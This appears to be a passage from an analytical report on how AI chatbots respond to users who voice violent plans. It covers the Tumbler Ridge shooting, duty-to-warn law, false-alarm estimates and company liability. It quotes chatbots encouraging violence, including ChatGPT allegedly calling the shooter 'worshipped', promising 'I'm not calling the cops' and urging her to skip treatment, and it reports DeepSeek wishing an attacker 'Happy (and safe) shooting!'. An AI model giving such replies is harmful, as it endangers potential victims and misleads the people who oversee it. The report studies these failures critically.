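The high percentages for Perplexity and Meta AI measure facilitation, which was much more common than encouragement. ASIS International reported seven cases of encouragement from Character.AI, and DeepSeek wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reproduces CCDH's summary. Gizmodo reported that the testers used only one Character.AI character, from an anime series, so the seven cases may be weak evidence of how its other characters respond.

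Gizmodo thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour but still worrying, which seems fair. The testers knew what they were looking for, and CCDH campaigns for tighter controls on technology companies. The percentages also don't separate out answers that a search engine would have given as easily, which is especially a problem for Perplexity because it is designed to search the web. But the testers had included clues to what the boys were planning, so the companies can't defend the answers just by saying the information was public.

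*Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, a repost of an article from The Verge, includes replies from five companies. Meta told CNN that it had made a fix but gave no details. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Character.AI pointed to its prominent disclaimers and said that conversations with its characters are fictional. Character.AI's reply is the weakest of the five, because the test was about a user whose plan was supposed to be real.

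Repeating the 18 scenarios would be the best way to check whether the changes worked. *DelusionEval* used later models but different conversations. Claude did best in the CCDH test, but in *DelusionEval* GPT-5.4 discouraged violence more than twice as often as any Claude model. A boy who hints at a school shooting in a short chat may be easier to recognise than an adult who voices a violent wish in the middle of a long delusional story. A company could therefore do well on one test and still miss many of the users the other covers.

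### Whether to refuse or keep talking

Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should give practical help to a user who has announced an attack, but people disagree about what it should do after declining. It could end the conversation, perhaps with the number of a crisis line, or stay and try to talk the user out of the attack.

The main clinical argument for staying in the conversation is that talking about violent or suicidal thoughts can help patients. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, cite research to this effect, and they distinguish such talk from indulging in the fantasy, which might make things worse. Their evidence is more extensive for suicide, including a review of whether asking about it gives people the idea. For harming others, they cite an article that proposes a theory of anger.

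This research is about patients talking to clinicians. A therapist can hear that a patient is drunk, remember what he said last month and call a colleague. Moore and colleagues warn that chatbots may struggle to adapt these conversations to each patient's circumstances.

The clinical argument also makes the 59.6% rate of validation in their logs hard to interpret. A good therapist might tell a furious man that his anger is understandable, but would then ask what he meant to do and argue against violence. In the logs, validation was more than three times as common as discouragement, so the chatbots often seem to have sympathized with users without arguing against violence.

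There are also practical reasons to keep talking. A user who is refused can switch to another chatbot, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote that she would do so after a series of cautious replies. If Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot had ended the conversation at the first mention of an assassin, it would not have sent the message that he said made him give himself up, but it also would not have expressed approval of his plan.

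The argument for ending the conversation is that a chatbot may not reliably dissuade someone. Each further reply gives it another chance to say something harmful, and the safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer. Questions meant to calm a user could also help him rehearse if he answers by going over his plan. Even neutral replies can be a problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies about their quarrels as approval.

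According to Moore and colleagues, many companies now say in their published rules that a model should discourage violence and self-harm and direct the user to crisis services run by people. They give the example of the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A general rule like this is useful for the first reply, but it does not specify how long the chatbot should continue if the user ignores the advice.

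Repeatedly giving users the number of a crisis line may not be enough. Many of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues read went through several crises while using a chatbot, so the researchers doubt that crisis lines work for everyone. They suggest that trained crisis workers could read flagged conversations and join them directly. Unlike the chatbot, a worker could, for example, notice that the user has stopped making sense and arrange for someone to visit. But users would have to accept that a stranger might read what they had typed in confidence.

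Juneja and Lomidze provide some indirect evidence on which replies work. GPT-5 judged none of the 23 replies in which Replika refused or set a limit to be harmful, and only one of the 56 that steered the user towards another subject. This evidence for both approaches is partly circular, because GPT-5 was judging whether the reply itself looked harmful, and a refusal rarely does. The users were also software, so the study could not show whether a refusal would have made a real person calmer, angrier or more secretive.

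*DelusionEval* has a similar limit, because the user's next message came from the old log regardless of what the new model wrote. Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people tempted to do something mild but unkind, such as sending an abusive message to a former friend. They could randomly assign them to a chatbot that refused to help and stopped, or to one that refused and then tried to dissuade them, and count how many had sent the message a week later. Companies could also compare what real users do after each kind of reply, including how many repeat the threat or never come back.

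### The warehouse clerk's disclosure

Suppose that the clerk types that he is going to hurt his supervisor on Friday, and asks for help planning it.

A chatbot designed to refuse and stop declines to help with hurting anyone, gives the user a crisis line number and ends the conversation. He gets no plan and no further sympathy for his grievance. If he was testing whether anyone would take him seriously, the abrupt ending might make him reconsider, or it might confirm his belief that nobody will listen. If he has told no one else, he now has nobody to talk to about the idea, and he may ask his next question elsewhere without explaining why.

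A chatbot designed to dissuade him declines the same request. It tells him plainly that attacking the supervisor would be wrong, and asks whether he might do it tonight. It can acknowledge that losing the promotion hurt without agreeing that the supervisor stole it, since it has heard only the clerk's side. It might then ask whether his brother could come over, and suggest he stay away from work on Friday. If he says he was only venting, it can talk about the promotion while watching for the threat to return.

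The second approach seems better for the first few replies, particularly if the clerk is still undecided, but the chance that the chatbot will encourage or facilitate violence at least once grows as the conversation continues. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 did so in 0.7% of replies. If the clerk's chatbot did so at the same rate, and each reply were independent, the chance of at least one such reply in the next 20 would be about 13% (1 − 0.993²⁰). At GPT-4o's rate of 9.3%, it would be about 86%.

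These calculations are rough. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had already gone badly, so the rates are probably too high for most users. Bad replies also tend to cluster, which would lower the chance of seeing at least one. But the difference between 13% and 86% suggests that the right policy depends on the model. A company whose chatbot often replies badly would do better to stop early, while one with a more reliable chatbot has a stronger case for continuing.

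One compromise is to let the chatbot try to dissuade the clerk for a limited number of replies, then pass him to a trained person. The company could also have a separate program check each reply against the threat and the last few messages. Because that program would not read three weeks of complaints about the supervisor, its judgments might be less likely to reflect the clerk's view of the supervisor. It would still need a record of the threat. Otherwise, the clerk could return on Thursday with an ordinary-looking question about the supervisor's shifts, and the chatbot might answer it.

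## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and whether companies should warn the police

A chatbot company can refer a user to the police if that person seems likely to attack somebody. In June 2025 OpenAI considered referring Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. It closed her ChatGPT account but did not contact the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

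The victims' families say OpenAI had a warning and did not share it. OpenAI says its reviewers found no plan definite enough to report. They disagree about what happened inside the company, which internal documents could settle, and about how sure a company should be before it involves the police.

### From the flagged account to the shooting

Van Rootselaar had two ChatGPT accounts and in March 2024 opened the one she used last, according to Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026). By December 2024 she had told ChatGPT that she wanted to carry out "a historical shooting".

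In June 2025 she spent several days on the other account describing scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI's software flagged it. About a dozen employees then debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some of them thought she might attack people in real life and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

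The plaintiffs describe this decision in much more damaging terms. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Thirty other people who were at the school sued in September 2026, alleging that the investigators were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

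Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and public relations played no part. In a motion of 6 December, OpenAI also denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved, or that it was protecting its valuation. Both sides accept that OpenAI considered a referral. Emails from June 2025 should show who made the decision and what reasons they gave, so this part of the dispute may not last long.

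About two days after the ban, Van Rootselaar went back to her other account and used it until the day of the shooting. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the police released her name.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed six more people and herself. The RCMP (2026), Canada's national police force, lists the victims at the house as a 39-year-old woman and an 11-year-old boy, and those at the school as four 12-year-olds, a 13-year-old and a 39-year-old woman who was an educational assistant. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

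### OpenAI's apology and its new rules

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She said that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" on the account in June 2025, and that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

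O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flagging is. In April Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. "I believe an apology is necessary," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI has said less about when the rules changed, and did not give Global News the exact date when asked. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by January 2026, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, including the shooter's. Solomon asked for roughly this in March, when he told Altman to reassess every message flagged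 in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported that local police had already gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. The RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) says police had never seized the shotgun investigators believe she used at home or the main gun she used at the school. Officers who received a referral in June 2025 might have searched for more guns, or they might have talked to her, found no crime and left. Still, her messages would have given them new information about a person they were already worried about.

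### Two readings of the same chat log

OpenAI tried to keep the chat log secret. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of it released but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Five days later, the court unsealed Stacey's amended complaint, which quotes the log at length.

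Several of the quoted replies read as encouragement. In August and September 2025, Van Rootselaar asked how the news would cover her if she shot and killed more than twenty people. ChatGPT allegedly told her she would be "infamous" and "worshipped", and made up online fans who praised her. In conversations about attacking shopping malls in Alberta, it wrote, "I'm not calling the cops." ChatGPT at first encouraged her to get treatment for her mental health, but after she said she hated hospitals, it told her to forget them for now and "just stay with me". ChatGPT sent her its last messages around midday on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

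In its December motion, OpenAI again said the log contained more than 1,800 refusals and over 500 messages urging her to seek professional help. It added that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any of the plaintiffs.

All of these quotations and counts could be accurate. The counts are useful for judging how ChatGPT usually treated her, because a lawyer with thousands of messages to choose from can nearly always find a few terrible ones. But one genuine reply would be enough to prove that ChatGPT had at some point encouraged her to kill people, even if it refused on 1,800 other occasions.

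Neither side has published how many of her violent requests ChatGPT granted, which would be the most useful figure. Stacey alleges that ChatGPT sometimes granted requests it had first refused, so OpenAI may be counting some granted requests as refused.

The number of refusals is also a problem for OpenAI. If ChatGPT refused one user 1,800 times, OpenAI's systems had about 1,800 signs that she was making inappropriate requests. Some of the requests may have had nothing to do with violence, and the dates of the refusals matter. But the more often ChatGPT refused her, the harder it is to explain why nobody looked at the second account.

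OpenAI says it did not know the second account was hers. That would excuse its failure to connect the account with the earlier ban, but it doesn't explain why the messages themselves did not lead to a review. Repeated discussion of attacking malls would have warranted one whoever the user was. Investigators would need to know whether the software flagged any of those messages and, if it did, what happened next.

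Most of the worst replies came after June 2025, so they aren't evidence that the reviewers ignored them. The "historical shooting" message came before the ban, but Van Rootselaar already had the later account. It is unclear which account she sent the message from, so the reviewers may never have seen it.

Stacey also quotes a reply in which ChatGPT told her, "I know what I'm helping with." This apparent confession is weak evidence that the software knew anything, because a language model that has been writing violent stories for months is likely to continue in the same style, and a guilty accomplice is a familiar character. The reply is better evidence about the preceding conversation, which must have been explicit enough to make such an answer likely. A separate program checking the conversation for danger could probably have recognised it too.

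### The Tarasoff rule

American courts developed a duty to warn for therapists in the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to keep away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

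Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or if a competent therapist would have. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step, depending on the case. Many other states adopted a version of the rule, although some allow therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

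The law does not usually make people protect strangers from each other, but the court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. People who want to extend the duty to chatbot companies can argue that a user may tell a chatbot something he has told nobody else, and that a company that sells a chatbot as a confidant has invited him to. They can also argue that a referral is a small burden on the company compared with the loss of a life. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's employees had read the messages and discussed what to do about them, so the company can't claim that nobody noticed.

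OpenAI's position also differs greatly from a therapist's. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and has met all of them. She can ask a patient what he meant, watch his face as he answers and see him again next week. OpenAI's reviewers have only a stranger's writing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that most of them are not dangerous. According to Law360, OpenAI has argued in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn anyone.

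Even if a court treated OpenAI like a therapist, the families might lose on this point, because California has narrowed the rule since 1976. By statute, a therapist is now liable for failing to warn only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The state's courts had already set a similar limit. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The court found that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy had not threatened any particular child.

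OpenAI's count of more than 10,000 messages would help it under this rule, because if Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school or anyone in it, she had not identified her victims to ChatGPT.

This limit on the duty produces strange results when the warning goes to the police. The warehouse clerk who wants to hurt his supervisor has identified a victim, so a therapist who heard his threat would have to act. The therapist would have no such duty if a teenager hoped to kill as many strangers as possible, although she is probably more dangerous. The limit made sense for warning victims, because a therapist can't call everyone in a city, but the police can visit the person who made the threat without knowing a victim's name.

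Canadian law is a little broader. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what he had learned about a man who planned to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, even though lawyer-client privilege would normally have protected it. The decision permits, but does not require, a warning when there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of serious injury or death, and urgency.

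The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may achieve nothing. The psychologist told them about Poddar, and they released him. To be sure of protecting Tarasoff, the psychologist would have had to warn her as well. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, where no victim could have been warned in June 2025, preventing the attack would have depended on what the police did with the information.

### Whether a threat has to be imminent

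OpenAI has described its old threshold in two ways. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company would refer a user who posed "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote about credible and imminent planning, which is a stricter test because people can be dangerous before they have planned anything or without typing out their plans.

A threat is credible if the person probably means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack is likely to happen soon. When the reviewers looked at Van Rootselaar's account in June, her attack on a school was eight months away, so they were right that it was not imminent in the literal sense. They may have been wrong about whether she was a credible danger. But even a reviewer who knew she would attack the following February would have had trouble calling it imminent.

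The word probably comes from laws about emergencies. The US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what some providers may disclose, allows them to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception, and OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests uses almost the same wording. A company that refers only emergencies is therefore fairly safe legally, but it might need a law that clearly permitted it to refer less urgent cases. Corley was not convinced that the American act applies to ChatGPT at all. If it doesn't, OpenAI has had more freedom to refer users than its policy suggests.

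There are two good arguments for a lower threshold. One is that people often plan attacks for months, as Jaswant Singh Chail did. If a company waits until an attack is imminent, the police may have only hours, and their one realistic option is to send armed officers. With several months, they could begin more gently, for example by talking to the user's parents or sending a mental health nurse.

The other argument for warning the police is that they have information the company lacks. In June 2025 OpenAI had read Van Rootselaar's violent messages, which the police had not seen. But as far as anyone has shown, OpenAI did not know that police had removed guns from her home. Each fact was grounds for concern, and together they were much more worrying. A company that decides by itself whether a threat is credible has to do so without knowing the user's address history, police record or access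 to weapons, which are some of the best evidence available.

This suggests two thresholds. For a low-level concern, the company could send a limited report to a trained threat assessment team, who would check it against police records before deciding whether to act. The company would ask for an immediate visit only if an attack seemed close. OpenAI's revised criteria move some way towards this by no longer requiring a target, a method and a date, though the company still says it is looking for an imminent risk.

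### How many false alarms there would be

A lower threshold means more reports about harmless people. Very few users are planning an attack, so even excellent software would flag far more harmless people than would-be attackers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack this year. Software that flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else would find 990 planners, but it would also flag about 1 million people who are planning nothing. Unless there was other evidence against them, a flagged user would almost certainly be harmless.

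Human reviewers could read the flagged conversations before the company refers anyone to the police. Suppose the reviewers refer 90% of the planners whose conversations they read and 1% of the other users. The police then check their records and visit 80% of the planners referred to them and 10% of the others.

| Stage | Real planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
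| Software flags | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers refer to the police | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Police visit after checking records | 713 | about 1,000 | 42% |

Human review raises the chance that a reported user is a real planner from about one in 1,000 to about one in 12, while wrongly clearing only 99 of the planners. The work would also be affordable. At ten minutes for each flagged user, it would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 93 full-time staff.

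Reviewers could use a stricter threshold than the one in the table and refer only the clearest cases. They might then refer 60% of the planners who reached them and 0.1% of the others, which would be 594 planners and about 1,000 harmless people. The table's looser threshold would add 297 planners and about 9,000 harmless people, or roughly 30 wrongful referrals for each extra planner.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the 30. Many people would accept it if a police analyst searched a database, found nothing and deleted the report, but far fewer would if armed officers went to all 30 homes.

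The real figures are probably worse than these. No company has shown that its software can detect 99% of attackers, and some attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, reviewers with the same error rates would wrongly refer about 100,000 people. Reviewers may also repeat the software's mistakes, such as taking a violent story for a real threat, because they read the same messages.

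Referrals may still be useful despite this calculation. It shows that a company should not send automated flags straight to the police, and that checks by people with different information are very valuable. OpenAI already has human reviewers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software flagged the right account and some of the staff who read it recognised the danger, so the failure came after the stage where most false alarms arise.

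### Privacy, police visits and users who stop confiding

Wrongful referrals can do serious harm. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. That is reasonable, because a visit by armed officers could frighten someone already in crisis, and such visits occasionally end in a death.

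The police may also go to the wrong person, since people share accounts and register them under false names. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, members of the public accused an uninvolved person in Ontario whose name was similar to the killer's, and the RCMP had to issue a statement clearing that person. The RCMP also warned that heavy coverage of a shooting can lead to more false reports. Companies are likely to be most eager to refer users to the police at such times.

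Another problem with a worldwide rule is that some police forces cannot be trusted. In an authoritarian country, a user who fantasises about killing the president may be a dissident venting anger, and a referral could put him in prison for years. A company would have to refuse to refer users to some governments, and decide in advance which ones.

Human review also intrudes on people who never hear from the police. In the invented example, strangers read the private conversations of about a million harmless users. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI misled people about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of chats. Many users surely don't realise that anyone might read what they type. OpenAI could fix that quite easily by telling them plainly, in the chat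 window, when staff may read a conversation and when the company would contact the police.

Companies also have a selfish interest in privacy. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law when it argued for sealing Van Rootselaar's log, but Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. The provincial government wanted the log released. This is a reason to be sceptical when a company cites privacy to keep embarrassing documents secret, but it has little bearing on living users, who have their own good reasons for wanting their conversations kept private.

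The most troubling objection is that referrals could lead to more violence. If users learn that a chatbot company reports threats, some will stop mentioning their violent thoughts or move to a chatbot whose maker monitors nothing. The company then loses its chance to dissuade them or warn anyone. William Clark, a judge who dissented in the Tarasoff case, made this argument about therapy. He predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that the people who most needed treatment would go without it.

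Some evidence suggests that he was right. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different versions of the Tarasoff rule. He estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to give warnings had increased homicides by 5%. That is a surprisingly large effect, given that most killers were not in therapy. Something else may also have changed in those states at about the same time. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn must save lives.

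Chatbot users might react more strongly than patients or hardly at all. They can switch to another product in a minute, whereas a patient who gives up therapy loses a relationship with a particular person. Van Rootselaar, however, kept discussing attacks with ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her for it. ChatGPT may have reassured her by writing that it would not call the police. OpenAI should at least stop ChatGPT from making such promises, which are misleading if its staff may call the police.

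Fear of referrals could also stop people who threaten nobody from seeking help, such as the suicidal man who felt able to talk to ChatGPT because it would not call the police. There are probably far more users like him than would-be killers, and if even a small share of them stopped seeking help, the resulting harm could outweigh the harm that referrals prevented. OpenAI partly addressed this in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. A rule about threats to others needs a similar limit, which will reassure suicidal users only if they know about it.

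These objections apply mainly to automatic or careless reporting, and none is a good reason to keep quiet about a user whom trained staff consider dangerous. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's investigators had read the conversations and judged that this user posed a real threat. Referring her to the police would have added one case and required no new surveillance. A company that pays experts to assess threats should overrule them only for a strong reason, and it should record that reason.

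### Published figures and proposed laws

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 10 emergency requests for user data from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one of them. In the first half of 2026 it received 28. Between the same two periods, requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620.

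In these cases, the authorities approached OpenAI. They don't include users whom OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative, so they don't show how often it makes referrals or whether the new criteria have increased the number. In the letter, O'Leary promised transparency about reporting to the police, and publishing the number of referrals would be the obvious first step.

OpenAI does publish the number of reports it makes about child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Federal law requires these reports, and their number shows that OpenAI can run a large reporting system when it has to. But a similar law for threats would require much more judgement. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, and software can often match it with a known one, whereas a violent sentence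 may be a threat, a joke or a line from a film script.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, argues for a law that would require companies to report clear threats to the police and have an independent body of experts decide difficult cases. It concedes that mandatory reporting might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, where it was not obvious that the threat was credible and imminent, so the expert body matters more for cases like this one.

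An independent body would have no share price to protect and could develop consistent standards for every company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people now looking at these safety systems are the people who make money from them. But the body would have to work quickly, and even more strangers would read private conversations. It would also see only the cases that companies sent it, so it would not learn of a dangerous user if a company's software missed them or its managers decided the case was clear and closed it.

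Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, takes the opposite view in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). He would rather have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than oblige them to report more users. Transparency would avoid many needless referrals and let outsiders criticise a reporting threshold before someone dies. But transparency alone would not have changed the decision in June 2025. If OpenAI had published and followed its rule that a threat must be imminent to be reported, it would still have closed the account without telling anyone.

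Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, said that if OpenAI did not change its practices very quickly, "the government's going to be making changes". Ministers planned to make those changes through two bills, on privacy and on online harms, according to The Logic. OpenAI has since created a direct channel to the Canadian police, DW reported. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said in September that OpenAI had walked away from mediation and that the province intended to join the families' litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia is now suing OpenAI for negligence.

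In the United States, the companion laws in New York and California and the proposed GUARD Act deal mainly with children and self-harm, not threats to others, so courts may rule on such threats before legislators act. If a judge finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn the people of Tumbler Ridge, every chatbot company will immediately have to lower its threshold for reporting users, probably by reporting almost anyone whose chats might later be used against it in court.

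A statute could avoid that by protecting companies that make a careful decision, even if it turns out to be wrong. In return, the statute could require them to record who made each decision and to publish how many users they flagged, how many their staff recommended referring to the police and how many they referred. The police would need to publish what they found when they followed up. Legislators could then use these figures to calculate how many harmless people the police visit for each real threat.

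## Whether the company is liable for what the chatbot said

A court could decide that OpenAI had no duty to call the police and still hold it liable for what ChatGPT wrote. That liability might be criminal or civil. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, people who have suffered harm usually sue for money, and they only have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. A company can therefore avoid conviction and still have to pay damages over the same conversation.

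By May 2026, no civil suit against an AI company in the United States had led to a judgment against the company, according to *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star. Lawyers on both sides are mostly arguing from older cases about books, guns and telephone services.

### Whether a person in ChatGPT's place would be guilty of murder

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, says that if ChatGPT were a person, he would charge it as "a principal in first-degree murder", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. In Florida, a principal is anyone who commits a crime or helps with it. But under the state's standard jury instructions, a helper is guilty only if he consciously intended the crime to happen, and if his words or actions were meant to help and did help.

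Whether this covers ChatGPT's replies to Phoenix Ikner depends on who we imagine giving them. Someone at a university information desk who tells a student when the union is busy has done nothing wrong. A friend who has guessed that the student is planning a shooting, and answers because he hopes it will succeed, is guilty of murder. The case is harder if the friend suspects the plan but answers out of habit. A prosecutor could charge him and ask the jury to infer that he intended the shooting. Uthmeier may therefore be right that such a person would face charges, but a conviction is much less certain.

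In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), who teaches criminal law, expects OpenAI's developers to have a defence similar to the one that succeeded in *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that this did not make him guilty, because he did not intend to further their crimes and had no special stake in them. The defence might be weaker after a shooting, because the court also suggested that knowledge alone could be enough when the crime is very serious. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developers knew what the user intended. Sheppard writes that Ikner had made his intentions clear, but in the published questions from the day of the shooting he never says he means to shoot anyone.

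Another problem is whose state of mind counts. News From The States reported that Uthmeier accepts ChatGPT is not a person and says he is investigating the corporation. American courts generally hold a company responsible for a crime its employees commit in the course of their work, if they acted at least partly for its benefit. Some courts have also combined what different employees knew. But combining their knowledge can't establish an intention to kill if no employee had one.

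The engineers who trained ChatGPT and the managers who released it had presumably never heard of Ikner. A reviewer who had read his messages would be a better candidate, but Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, alleges that ChatGPT failed to flag the exchanges for human review, according to News4JAX (2026). That allegation is useful in a negligence claim, but it would help OpenAI against a murder charge because it implies that nobody at the company knew about the exchanges.

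Knowledge would be easier to prove in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's staff read some of the killer's messages months before the killings. But the employees who wanted to tell the police plainly did not intend her to kill anyone, and there is no sign that the managers who decided against it did either. On the evidence made public so far, a murder conviction looks nearly impossible in either case.

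Sheppard suggests changing the law so that prosecutors could rely on a chatbot's "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when it fully knows of a likely crime and still gives unequivocal help. But nobody can imprison a chatbot, so the punishment would fall on people whose own state of mind the court had not examined. A crime defined by the company's conduct, such as releasing a chatbot without testing how it responds to threats, would be fairer and probably easier to prove.

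### Recklessness, and the law in England and Canada

The lawyers AFP consulted thought recklessness or negligence would be more plausible charges than murder. They said such charges are often misdemeanours with light sentences. In Florida, however, a killing through "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, which is a felony. Culpable negligence means a reckless disregard for human life.

An executive could be reckless about users in general without having heard of Ikner, so OpenAI's internal documents are very important. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a clear-cut case would probably need documents showing that the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. Uthmeier has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, the dates of any changes, and charts of its managers on three dates, including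 the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Whether he charges the company depends on what these records show, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker thinks there may be no criminal liability if someone misused the chatbot in a way that was unforeseeable despite reasonable precautions.

American prosecutors have won convictions against companies before, including Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests. Tokson thinks the Florida case is different because a product encouraged the crime, whereas people made the choices in the earlier cases. That difference may be smaller than it seems, because employees decided what safeguards ChatGPT would have, and a jury could judge those decisions much as it would judge an engineer's decision to rig a test. Prosecutors would still have to prove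 beyond reasonable doubt that the decisions caused the deaths, which would be very hard if Ikner could have found most of the answers elsewhere.

English law would be harsher on the friend who suspects and answers anyway, if he had come to believe the crime would happen. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something that could encourage or assist a crime if he believes that the crime will happen and that his act will encourage or assist it. He need not want the crime to happen, and he can be guilty even if it never does. In Britain, a company can also commit corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. Prosecutors do not have to find one guilty individual, so this offence fits a badly supervised chatbot better than murder does.

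The Supreme Court of Canada decided in *R. v. Hamilton* (2005) that a person can be guilty of counselling a crime if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk that his words will lead to it. The defendant had sold computer files that included instructions for committing crimes. This standard is lower than the conscious intent Florida requires, but a prosecutor would again need to show that someone at the company knew of the risk.

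### Negligence and the user's own crime

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. Florida's courts generally recognise a duty when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. Joshi says OpenAI was careless for not building ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate a specific plan, Martin reported.

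OpenAI's most natural defence is that Ikner committed the crime. Courts often hold that somebody else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, but not when the risk of that very crime made the conduct careless. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop had sold a rifle to a man who was very drunk, and he shot his former girlfriend with it. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for such a sale.

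Joshi's claim of negligent entrustment rests on the same idea, since it means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. The claim is harder to prove against OpenAI than against a shop assistant who can see that a customer is drunk. Joshi has to show that Ikner's messages made the danger about as obvious to OpenAI, and that ChatGPT's help was closer to a dangerous object, such as a rifle, than to ordinary information, such as a campus map.

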